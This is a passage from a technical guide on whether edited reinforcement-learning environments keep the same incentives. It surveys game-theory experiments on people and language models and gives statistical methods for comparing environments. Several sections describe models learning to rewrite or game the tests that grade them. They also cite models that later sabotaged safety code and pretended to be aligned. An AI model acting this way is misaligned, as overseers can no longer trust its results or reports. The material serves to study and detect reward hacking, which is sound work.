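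Normalisation can also turn small reward differences into large ones. If four responses get rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the last one has a normalised score of −1.73. If all four solve the task but the last loses 0.01 for length, its score is again −1.73. When the model solves every sample, a penalty that the developer intended as a tie-breaker therefore lowers a response's score as much as failing the task would.

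The reverse happens with random rewards. Suppose the developer randomly adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from the reward in each episode of A, whatever the agent does. The expected returns don't change, but for an agent that chooses evenly, the standard deviation of the rewards rises from 0.62 to 1.18. With large groups, the average GRPO update shrinks by nearly half. If the random amount were the same for the whole group, it would cancel.

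GRPO is less sensitive to potential shaping than PPO, at least when it scores whole responses. The shaping terms add up to minus the potential of the prompt, which is the same for every response in the group, so subtracting the group mean removes them. This works only if the potential is zero at the end of the response and the score is based on the properly discounted total reward. If the developer scores each step separately, shaping can still affect learning.

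PPO and GRPO also usually clip their updates. Once an update has raised an action's probability by a set fraction, often 20%, the algorithm stops reinforcing that action further in that update. With a 20% limit, test-only code can become about 1.2 times as likely in A before clipping takes effect. In B the limit applies separately to each of the two decisions, so the combined probability can become about 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as large. Clipping therefore allows an option's probability to change faster when the option takes more steps.

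When training penalizes drift from a starting model, the scale of the reward affects the final policy. In the earlier example with such a penalty, doubling every reward in A but not the penalty raises honest repair from 66.5% to 86.7% of episodes and cuts reporting failure from 9.0% to 1.6%. The original and doubled rewards rank policies in the same order, but the two trained policies would stay different however long training continued.

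When a developer combines such a penalty with GRPO and keeps it separate from the normalised reward, doubling all the rewards no longer matters, but their spread does. Random noise that doesn't favour any action increases the spread, which weakens the normalised rewards relative to the penalty, so the trained model stays closer to its starting behaviour.

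## How people and language models behave in equivalent games

Experimenters have given people and language models two versions of the same game and compared how they play each one. They keep the incentives fixed and change only the presentation, for example by drawing a tree instead of a table, multiplying every payoff by ten, or telling a different story about the same choices.

### Trees and tables in the laboratory

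In 1990 the economist David Kreps asked whether two game trees with the same payoff table could lead reasonable people to play differently. *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* concludes from experiments on public goods, shared resources and coordination that they can.

Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson (1994), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, showed people two-person games as trees and tables. All the games had the same equilibrium outcomes, but the presentation significantly affected which strategy people chose. Cooper and Van Huyck (2003), in *Evidence on the equivalence of the strategic and extensive form representation of games*, compared small trees shaped like the entry game with the matching tables and also found systematic differences.

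Some experiments use the strategy method, which asks people for a complete plan in advance instead of letting them move step by step. The plan includes decisions for situations that play might never reach. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method* reports a meta-analysis in which acceptance rates are 20 percentage points higher when people respond to an actual offer than when they write a plan for every possible offer. The same paper also reports an experiment that randomised only the responder's procedure. Responding to an actual offer increased acceptance by as much as adding 34% of the whole sum to the offer would have.

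Battigalli (2024) notes in *Cognitive Hierarchies and the Strategy Method* that the strategy method isn't valid for people whose preferences shift during the game for psychological reasons. The meta-analysis found fewer rejections of real insulting offers than of imagined ones, which is the opposite of what anger, an obvious candidate for such a shift, should produce.

People also played differently in the centipede games described earlier when they chose a whole plan. *Representation effects in the centipede game* reports that play moved further from the equilibrium when experimenters made the payoffs harder to read without changing the game. It attributes this to some players failing to recognise which game they are in.

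These experiments control the money, but people may care about other things too. A responder who enjoys punishing a stingy offer has different payoffs from the ones the experimenter set. Experiments on language models have a similar problem, because the points in a game described in a prompt are only text, and usually nobody updates the model's weights according to its score. Such experiments show how an already trained model responds to two descriptions of a game, but not whether training in the two games would produce the same policy.

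### Multiplying every payoff

Rescaling is a clean test because multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number preserves every best response, so theory predicts no effect at all. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with five commercial models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of a model play suspects under interrogation. They choose simultaneously in each of ten rounds, and each tries to minimise its own total penalty. At the original scale, the penalties for one player in one round are:

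| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 2 | 10 |
| Defect | 0 | 6 |

The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. They also wrote the prompts in five languages and added a line telling each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. They ran every combination ten times per model, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

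The table gives the lowest and highest average cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two columns give the effect of the persona, meaning the cooperation rate of players told they were cooperative minus that of players told they were selfish, in percentage points:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect at scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Persona effect at larger scales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
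| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Ten averages will differ a little by chance, so Han and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates. They shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. Shuffling rarely produced a gap as large as Claude's (p = 0.0025) and never one as large as any of the other four.

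The models moved in different directions. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales. GPT also became more cooperative before levelling off, while Qwen became slightly less so. These movements partly cancel, so the average over all five models varies by only 15.4 points, compared with 63.6 for Grok.

When no penalty was above 1, all five models unexpectedly cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated less when called selfish, as expected, but Qwen and Grok never did.

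Theory predicts no effect from rescaling the penalties only if the agent cares about nothing else and responds to their values regardless of how the prompt writes them. Han and colleagues point out that the story or the persona, which stay the same as the penalties grow, could give the model other reasons to cooperate or defect. Suppose the story makes cooperating worth as much to the agent as avoiding a penalty of 3. In the last round, defecting saves 2 or 4 at the original scale, depending on what the other player does. At a tenth of that scale it saves only 0.2 or 0.4, so the agent cooperates, but at ten times the scale it saves 20 or 40, so the agent defects.

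If the reason to cooperate were fixed, cooperation would therefore fall as the penalties grew, which might fit Qwen's behavior but not GPT's or Grok's. A model of imitation and selection also predicts more defection at higher stakes. Han and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Unconditional defection was more common at the largest scale than at the smallest under all 80 settings they tried, but it became less common in the pooled data from the language models.

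The way numbers are written in the prompt could partly explain the results. The largest changes came at or below the original scale, where many of the penalties are decimals such as 0.02. The experiment can't separate the effect of a number's size from that of its notation, or either from the effects of each company's training.

Within every model, the gap between the highest and lowest cooperation rates was about twice as large in some languages as in others. The prompts weren't exact translations, since the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told the model to maximise a reward. That wording was the same at every scale, so it can't by itself explain why cooperation changed with scale within one language.

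### When the other player is similar

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) also rescaled a prisoner's dilemma in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, but found no qualitative effect. In their single-round game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The prompt specifies how similar the other agent's decision-making is to the model's own, from 0% to 100%.

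Without this information, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. With it, six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers multiplied the payoffs by 3 and by 10 for five representative models.

This result conflicts with the previous one less than it seems to. Kundu and colleagues only made the payoffs larger, while the biggest effects in the repeated game came from making them smaller. They also took only ten samples per setting, which gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points if a model cooperates half the time. The experiment could easily miss a change as small as Claude's 8 points in the repeated game.

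Another edit in the same study, which gave each player 3 extra points whenever the other player cooperated, did change behaviour. A player's own choice doesn't affect this bonus, so the new game is strategically equivalent to the old one. But Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma now cooperated almost every time once similarity reached 10% to 30%.

This makes sense if a model treats the other agent's choice as linked to its own. Suppose an agent thinks the other will match its choice with probability *b* and will otherwise defect. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*b*, and defecting pays 1, so cooperating is better when *b* is above 1/2. Multiplying both payoffs by 10 doesn't change this threshold. With the bonus, cooperating has an expected payoff of 5*b* and defecting still pays 1, so the threshold falls to 1/5.

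Philosophers call this evidential reasoning, and they disagree about whether it is rational. The proof that strategic equivalence preserves incentives assumes that the other players' behaviour stays fixed when one player considers switching strategies. An agent that reasons evidentially drops this assumption, so a term it supposedly can't influence becomes relevant to its choice. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker and defected at every similarity level, with or without the bonus.

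The models were less consistent when the wording changed. Telling an agent that its partner is 10% different should be the same as telling it that the partner is 90% similar. Gemini and GPT behaved much the same either way, but Gemma stopped cooperating unless the difference was 0%, and Claude defected throughout.

### Stories, numbers and labels

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on simple two-player games. One is a prisoner's dilemma in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same decision.

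In the basic version, the stories describe the outcomes only in words, and both players cooperated 47% of the time in the prisoner's dilemmas. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories raised the rate of Nash equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken (a game in which both players lose heavily if neither gives way) by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 14 models. Play that maximised the two players' total payoff fell by 10.6 points. Given only the numbers, without the story, models chose the equilibrium action in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas.

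The models again differed widely, which the averages don't show. Total-payoff play fell by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family and several other models, barely changed in Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and rose in Grok 4.1 Fast.

This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the rescaling result, because the versions don't contain the same information. A reader of the story has to guess how much worse one outcome is than another, which the table shows in numbers. The story also includes accidental escalation and moral costs, which may affect a model's choice in addition to the two payoffs in the table. A model that cooperates in the story and defects in the table could be responding sensibly to two different problems.

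Reordering the options has a smaller effect. In games where two players only have to pick the same option, Cobben and colleagues found a success rate of 85% with the default order and explicit payoffs. Randomising the order lowered this rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Choosing the first option isn't necessarily a mistake in these games, because players who see the same list can use its order to coordinate, even though the payoff table doesn't include that order.

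Labels can affect play even when there is no partner who might share them. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found consistent biases towards particular action letters in three open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 70B. Renaming strategies is the most basic change that equivalence allows, yet these biases partly explained why the models missed the action with the highest payoff.

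Older models reacted even more strongly to the story. Lorè and Heydari compared games set in a business meeting with the same games set in a conversation between friends. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed Lorè and Heydari's results from their published charts. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated in the business version and cooperated 98.7% of the time in the friendly one. GPT-3.5 changed less, from 8.7% to 32.3%. But in a game where cooperating is always best, it cooperated only 19% of the time in the business version and 43% in the friendly one. These models are long out of date, but the comparison shows that a model can play more consistently across stories and still play badly.

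These language-model studies all change the payoffs, the wording or the labels. None of them gives a model a game tree and then the matching payoff table, so they don't show whether that change affects models as it does people.

### The same reward with a different instruction

Presentation can also matter during training, when the model does receive the reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on arithmetic puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. The model also receives the file that tests its answer and can edit it. Apart from a basic reward for formatting, the model gets 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. Rewriting the test to accept anything therefore gets the same reward as solving the puzzle, and a higher reward than leaving the test alone when the model can't find a solution.

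The best policy cheats at least on the puzzles the model can't solve. But when the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzles.

The researchers then added a stage before reinforcement learning, in which the models imitated about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of those solutions cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hadn't learned to cheat before, still almost never cheated after the imitation stage. After reinforcement learning, it cheated on 96% of puzzles when it always chose its most likely output and on 85% with ordinary sampling. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the imitation data, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning environment was the same in every case, so identical incentives can produce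 very different behaviour if the starting models differ slightly.

Next, Khalifa and colleagues took the model that had imitated the full data and tried several changes to its reinforcement learning:

| Change | Cheating | Correct solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% to 96% after training | Fell during training |
| Tell the model not to edit the test | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Forbid it in stronger terms | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
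| Describe the loophole, then remove the description after training | Nearly 100% in training, almost none afterwards | Fell early in training, then partly recovered |
| Subtract 0.25 to 0.75 from the reward for cheating | Below 20% | Kept improving |

Only the last change, the penalty, affects the reward. Under the strong prohibition, the model produced no correct solutions and cheated little, although solving a puzzle or cheating on it would still have earned the full reward. The penalty worked better than best-response analysis would suggest. With a penalty of 0.25, cheating on an unsolved puzzle still earns 0.75 and failing earns nothing, so the best policy would still cheat on those puzzles.

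Describing the loophole is an example of inoculation prompting, a method that Khalifa and colleagues took from a 2025 paper by Wichers and colleagues. The developer tells the model during training that it can exploit the environment, and removes this instruction before using the model. Khalifa and colleagues told the models that they could make the test always return "True". Both models tested this way, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, exploited the loophole nearly every time during training, but almost never after the instruction was removed.

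### Prompts outside the training game

The inoculation text doesn't change the options or the rewards. It appears in every training episode, so it doesn't help the agent tell one episode from another. The environment therefore has the same reduced normal form with and without the text. In both versions, the best policies are the ones that make the test pass every time.

The difference lies in which prompts occur. The expected return of a policy π in training is

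J(π) = Σ P(x) · R(x, π),

where P(x) is the probability that training uses prompt x, and R(x, π) is the policy's expected return on that prompt. If a prompt never occurs in training, P(x) is zero, and the policy's behaviour there has no effect on J.

Suppose one policy always cheats, and another cheats only when the prompt describes the loophole. Both earn the full reward in training with the inoculation text, so the reward can't determine which one the model learns. Without the text, the first policy still earns the full reward, but the second has to solve the puzzles honestly and earns less whenever it fails. Training on the plain prompt therefore favours the policy that always cheats.

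The results suggest that inoculated models learned something close to the second policy. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the cheating depended on the prompt and that the models hadn't deeply internalised it. They tested only one loophole in two fairly small models, so the same separation may not occur elsewhere. The model uses the same weights for both prompts, and nothing in the reward prevents a habit learned with one from spreading to the other.

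Habits learned without inoculation did spread. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems that wasn't part of the reinforcement learning. They showed the model some of the tests for each problem and kept others hidden. Another language model then judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests had cheated, for example by copying the expected answers into the code:

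| Model | Cheating before any of this training | Cheating after imitation and reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

In the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had cheated by rewriting the test, but on HumanEval the models mainly wrote code that returned the visible answers, so they had learned something more general than one trick. The judge's agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

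Khalifa and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged code for safety research, and pretended to be aligned with their developers' aims. These situations weren't part of the original tasks or any equivalent version of them, so comparing training incentives couldn't have predicted the behaviour.

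The effect of penalising cheating can spread to other tasks in the same way. As Khalifa and colleagues increased the penalty in the arithmetic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%, although they never penalised cheating there.

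## Testing environments too large to write down

A language model that writes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can produce 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different outputs, so nobody can write out the game tree of a realistic coding environment. Developers can still compare two such environments. The method that takes the least work is to prove that the edit separating them does not change the incentives, which never requires the full tree. Without such a proof, they can run a selection of policies in both environments, search for a policy that the two reward differently, and train models in both.

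### Start with the edit

The developer lists every difference between the two versions and matches each one to a known result. These common edits keep the same policy ordering if the conditions hold:

| Edit | Conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Split one decision into two | The agent observes nothing new in between, and the extra step doesn't bring a discount, a charge or a time limit into play |
| Multiply the rewards | The multiplier is positive and the same in every environment the model trains on, and any penalty for drifting from the starting model grows by the same factor |
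| Add an amount per episode | The amount doesn't depend on anything the agent does |
| Add potential shaping | The discount matches the one in training, and the potential is zero wherever an episode can end |
| Add a random detail | It doesn't affect the rewards, and the agent can't see it |

A single difference that fits no row breaks the proof, but a proof that nearly works can sometimes still put a bound on that difference's effect. In the grid experiments of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, an episode that ran out of time kept about 4% of its last potential. If no potential is larger than 1 in size, this changes the gap between any two policies by at most 0.08, whatever the map and however little the agent sees. Policies that were further apart than that keep their order.

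A proof covers the edit the developer meant to make, but the code may do something else. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, had AI coding agents rewrite environments to run faster and checked the results in stages. They tested single components, then components working together, and then replayed 100 full episodes in the original and the rewrite with the same random seeds and actions. They compared every observation, reward and ending in these replays. In a Pokémon battle simulator with over 100,000 lines of code, the component tests caught 68% of the bugs, the interaction tests 24% and the replays 8%.

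Replays alone can show that something is wrong without showing where. A coding agent with only whole-episode tests failed to produce a working version of a simulated running robot in 42 attempts. With component tests, which catch errors such as a wrong sign in one of the forces, it succeeded in five.

If the edit is supposed to change the rewards, the replay should show exactly the predicted change. After potential shaping, for example, the discounted return of every finished episode should fall by the potential of its starting state.

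### Run a panel of policies

When there is no proof, the developer can choose a panel of policies and estimate each policy's return in both environments. A good panel includes checkpoints from different stages of training, the same model with different prompts, deliberately poor policies and scripted exploits.

If two environments order policies and random mixtures of policies the same way, the returns in one should be a positive affine function of the returns in the other. Plotting each policy's return in one environment against its return in the other should then give points on a rising straight line. A rising curve isn't enough, because it can preserve the order of the individual policies while changing the order of their mixtures.

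Suppose a developer rewrites the coding environment so that it multiplies every reward by 10 and subtracts 1 per episode. The developer also replaces the hidden check with a faster one. These are illustrative results from 2,000 episodes per policy in each version:

| Policy | Old return | New return | Predicted by the line | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always report failure | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
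| Starting model | 0.31 | 2.2 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| Starting model with a prompt to be careful | 0.38 | 2.7 | 2.8 | −0.1 |
| Checkpoint halfway through training | 0.47 | 3.8 | 3.7 | +0.1 |
| Final checkpoint | 0.55 | 4.4 | 4.5 | −0.1 |
| Scripted test-only code | 0.41 | 7.1 | 3.1 | +4.0 |

The line fitted to the first five policies is new return = 9.8 × old return − 0.9. This is close to the intended change, and sampling error explains the small residuals. The scripted exploit's new return is 4.0 above the line because the faster check misses 90% of test-only code, while the old one missed 70%. None of the other five policies writes test-only code, so the environments would have passed the test if the panel had not included the exploit.

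The developer should leave suspected exploits out of the fit. A line fitted to all six points would leave the five ordinary policies 0.5 to 0.9 below their predictions, so all five would look as if something had gone wrong.

The final checkpoint and the exploit also switch rank, with the checkpoint ahead in the old version and behind in the new one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies such reversals between environments with the same rewards but different dynamics, such as a simulator and the real world. It proves that if the agent can use any policy, including ones that change over time, two such environments either rank all policies alike or reverse some pair, unless one gives every policy the same return. So if two versions rank policies differently, there is nearly always a reversal to find.

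If only the rewards have changed, the developer can run each policy once and score the same episodes with both reward functions, which removes much of the noise. But they should compare each policy's average return, not individual episodes. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) compared a reward function with a shaped copy of it, episode by episode. The two reward functions were equivalent, but their returns had a correlation of about 0.37 because the starting state's potential varied from episode to episode. Averages avoid this problem, since every policy faces the same mix of starting states.

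### What a panel can miss

One policy off the line, by more than sampling error can explain, proves that the environments differ. No number of policies on the line proves that they are the same. A policy's return is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. With 20 states and three actions, the reward function has 60 expected rewards, and a panel of six policies gives six equations. The developer could therefore change the rewards in 54 independent directions without changing any of the six returns. At most 20 of those directions are potential shaping. The others change how policies outside the panel compare.

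Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove a related result. For any finite set of policies and any reward function, there is another that isn't equivalent to it but never reverses a pair in the set. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one straight line.)

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function to exploit this weakness. They took a maze in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal, and added a "mirage", a place far from the goal that gave more reward than the goal. An expert policy never went there, and a random one rarely did. On the expert's episodes, returns under the true and mirage rewards were almost perfectly correlated. But agents trained on the mirage reward scored −30.4 on the true reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the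 true reward. A policy that mixed expert and random moves exposed the difference, because it often got around the wall and then wandered.

### Search for a counterexample

Training found the mirage that the expert missed, which suggests using training as a search. The developer trains one agent in each environment and scores both agents in both. Cross-regret is how much an agent trained in the other environment loses, as a share of the range of possible returns:

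cross-regret in A = [J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B)] / [max J_A − min J_A],

where π_A and π_B are the agents trained in A and B. Skalse and colleagues use the same division by the range in STARC, so that the units of the reward don't matter. For the two versions of the coding environment, the scores might be:

| Trained in | Score in the old version | Score in the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | 0.57 | 4.7 |
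| New version | 0.40 | 7.0 |

If the worst policy gets 0 in the old version and −1 in the new one, the cross-regret is about 30% (0.17/0.57) in the old version and about 29% (2.3/8) in the new one. Each agent scores higher than the other in its own version, so this is another rank reversal.

Cross-regret can also be negative, which means that training in one environment didn't find the best policy there. This happened with Karten and colleagues' Pokémon simulator. Agents trained in the original won 31.3% of battles in either version, and agents trained in the fast version won 40.6% in both. A given agent scores the same in both versions, so the gap must come from training. A likely reason is that the original ran about 22,000 times slower, which makes it hard to give an agent enough practice.

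Low cross-regret is weak evidence of equivalence. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a reward function that gives the most reward to A, then C, then B. An agent following either ranking chooses A, so cross-regret is zero. If A later becomes unavailable, an agent following the reward function chooses C, the user's last choice.

A more direct search rewards the agent for finding submissions whose old and new rewards fall off the line. In the coding example, the developer can score each submission with both versions and train on the new reward minus 10 times the old one. A submission that both checks treat alike gets −1. Test-only code that only the old check catches gets 9 + 10 = 19, so the agent has a strong incentive to find it. A second run with the signs reversed rewards code that only the new check catches. If the dynamics differ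 too, the agent has to play an episode in each environment.

When the developer does score agents in both environments, they have to choose which environment's rewards to use. *UniLab* (2026) describes tests of robot controllers in two physics simulators. The tests keep the reward settings from the simulator where each controller trained, so that a change in score reflects the physics. A developer comparing incentives should instead use each environment's own rewards, because the rewards may differ too.

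Karten and colleagues point out that stronger agents reach situations that weaker ones never reach. A search that found nothing with one agent is therefore worth repeating when a stronger one is available.

### Matched training runs

None of this shows whether a particular learner will learn the same behaviour in both environments. To test that, the developer trains the same starting model in each with the same settings and compares, for example, how often each trained model writes test-only code on a common set of tasks.

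The usual mistake is to conclude that the environments are the same because a test found no significant difference. Suppose the rates are 50.0% and 51.5%, each from 100 episodes. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +13 percentage points, so the difference isn't significant, but a gap of ten points is still plausible.

An equivalence test presumes that the two environments differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. Before collecting data, the developer chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference in rates that would change a decision. One test must then reject the hypothesis that the new rate is lower than the old one by at least δ, and another must reject the hypothesis that it is higher by at least δ. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests, or TOST. With each test at the 5% level, the environments pass exactly when the 90%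 confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a formula for the sample size. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, each environment needs about

n = 2σ²(z₀.₉₅ + z₀.₉₀)² / δ²

observations, where σ² is the variance of one observation, z₀.₉₅ = 1.645 and z₀.₉₀ = 1.282. The second value is z₀.₉₀ rather than z₀.₈₀ because the test can fail on either side, and each side gets half of the 20% risk.

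For a success rate of 50%, σ² = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With a margin of five points, n = 2 × 0.25 × 2.927² / 0.05², or about 1,713 episodes per environment. With that many episodes, rates of 50.0% and 51.5% give an interval from −1.3 to +4.3 points, which passes because it lies within the margins of ±5 points. With 100 episodes each, no result near 50% could pass, because the interval would be too wide to fit within the margins.

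The number depends heavily on the margin and the true difference:

| Base rate | Margin | True difference | Episodes per environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 points | 0 | about 1,700 |
| 50% | 5 points | 2 points | about 3,400 |
| 50% | 2 points | 0 | about 10,700 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 0 | about 6,800 |

The last row is for rare behaviour. A margin of five percentage points would be too wide there, because two environments would count as equivalent even if sabotage occurred in 1% of episodes in one and nearly 6% in the other.

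Matching episodes can reduce the number needed when the same trained model runs in both environments. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) tests two settings of a robot controller on matched attempts and counts how often both succeed, both fail or only one succeeds. If the outcomes agree in 80% of pairs, about 690 pairs can replace 1,713 separate episodes in each environment. Repeated attempts at one prompt increase the number needed because their outcomes are correlated. With ten attempts per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, 1,713 episodes provide about as much information as 460 independent ones. Knopov and Shvai cite a 2024 guide by Miller that uses clustered standard errors to correct for this in language-model evaluations.

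### Count runs, not episodes

All these numbers describe two finished models. A claim about training needs many training runs, because another run in the same environment might have produced a different model. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, draw a comparison with studying rats in a maze. Timing one rat a thousand times would teach a researcher a lot about that rat but little about the species.

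*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows that comparing only a few training runs can be misleading. It reports ten runs of the same algorithm, with identical settings except for the random seed, split into two groups of five. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), even though it was due only to chance.

For claims about training, n in the formula is therefore the number of runs, and σ² is the variance between their scores. More episodes per run only remove the noise in measuring each model. The next table shows what ten runs per environment can establish, if the scores follow a roughly normal distribution:

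| Standard deviation between runs | 90% interval | Smallest margin with an 80% chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | ±1.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 points | ±3.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 10 points | ±7.8 points | 13.7 points |
| 20 points | ±15.5 points | 27.4 points |

So ten seeds can support a margin of five points only if the standard deviation across runs is below about 3.7 points.

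Averages can also hide runs that fail completely. In the 160-run shaping study, three of ten agents never learned the task in one condition, while all ten learned it in another. If failure had nothing to do with the condition, all three failures would fall in the same condition about 21% of the time. Ten successful runs don't show that a condition is reliable either, because if one run in ten fails, ten runs will contain no failures 35% of the time. Knopov and Shvai warn that when some runs fail completely, an equivalence test on averages can pass far too often, and they recommend inspecting the individual runs first.

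Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of runs needed to detect a difference. Current advice, such as that in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), is to run a pilot of about ten seeds, estimate the variance, and use it to calculate how many runs are needed. Small pilots tend to underestimate the variance. When Knopov and Shvai tried pilots of five runs per group on a collection of 1,000 small image classifiers, the resulting experiments passed 60% to 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Using a cautious upper estimate of the variance raised this to 78% to 80% but took about one and a half times as many runs. They also advise using fresh runs for the final test, with at least five per group.

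The same standard applies to published equivalence claims. Karten and colleagues report that all five of their environments passed TOST, with ten seeds each. But for the running robot, agents trained in the new version averaged 1,026 there and 1,133 in the reference version. The difference of 107 is larger than the margin of 100, so on those averages this environment can't have passed the test.

Two environments will also look alike if the model learns nothing in either. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues make a similar point about prompts, where a model can be perfectly consistent because it ignores the game. As a control, the developer also trains the model in a third version with deliberately changed incentives and checks that the comparison detects the change.

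### Wording the verdict

A verdict should name the standard that the environments met, the policies it covers and, for training results, the learner. It should also mention what would overturn it:

| Evidence | What it supports | What would overturn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof for the edit | Same policy ordering, for every policy | A condition that the code violates |
| Panel on one line | No detectable difference among these policies | One new policy off the line |
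| Low cross-regret | The best policies found in each version do about equally well in the other | A stronger optimiser that finds a better policy in either version |
| Matched training runs | The same behaviour within the margin, for this model and these settings | More runs, or a different model or algorithm |

If the developer of the coding environment restored the old check and repeated the tests, a reasonable verdict might be:

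> The new version multiplies rewards by 10 and subtracts 1 per episode, so it ranks policies in the same order as the old one. We plotted the average rewards of six policies in the new version against those in the old, including one policy scripted to write test-only code, and the points fell on a straight line within sampling error. Over ten training runs per version with our 8-billion-parameter model, the rate of test-only code differed by 0.8 percentage points (90% interval −2.1 to +3.7), which is within the 5-point margin we set in advance. We haven't tested other models. The result would not hold if training also penalized drift from the starting model and the penalty's coefficient were left unchanged.

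Several errors can make such a verdict wrong even when the statistics are right:

- The panel scores only the final code, while the training reward also depends on the written reasoning. A move that affects the reward is then missing from the comparison.
- The developer compares undiscounted returns although training discounts them. Patterson and colleagues recommend undiscounted returns for measuring performance when the discount is only a setting of the algorithm. A comparison of incentives needs the quantity that training maximises.
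- The panel contains only checkpoints from ordinary training, which may never have found the exploit that a later model will find.
- The developer matches the number of training steps after splitting a decision in two. The agent in the new version then completes fewer episodes, and the comparison mixes up the edit with the amount of practice.
- The developer chooses the margin after seeing the interval. Any result passes if the margin is wide enough.
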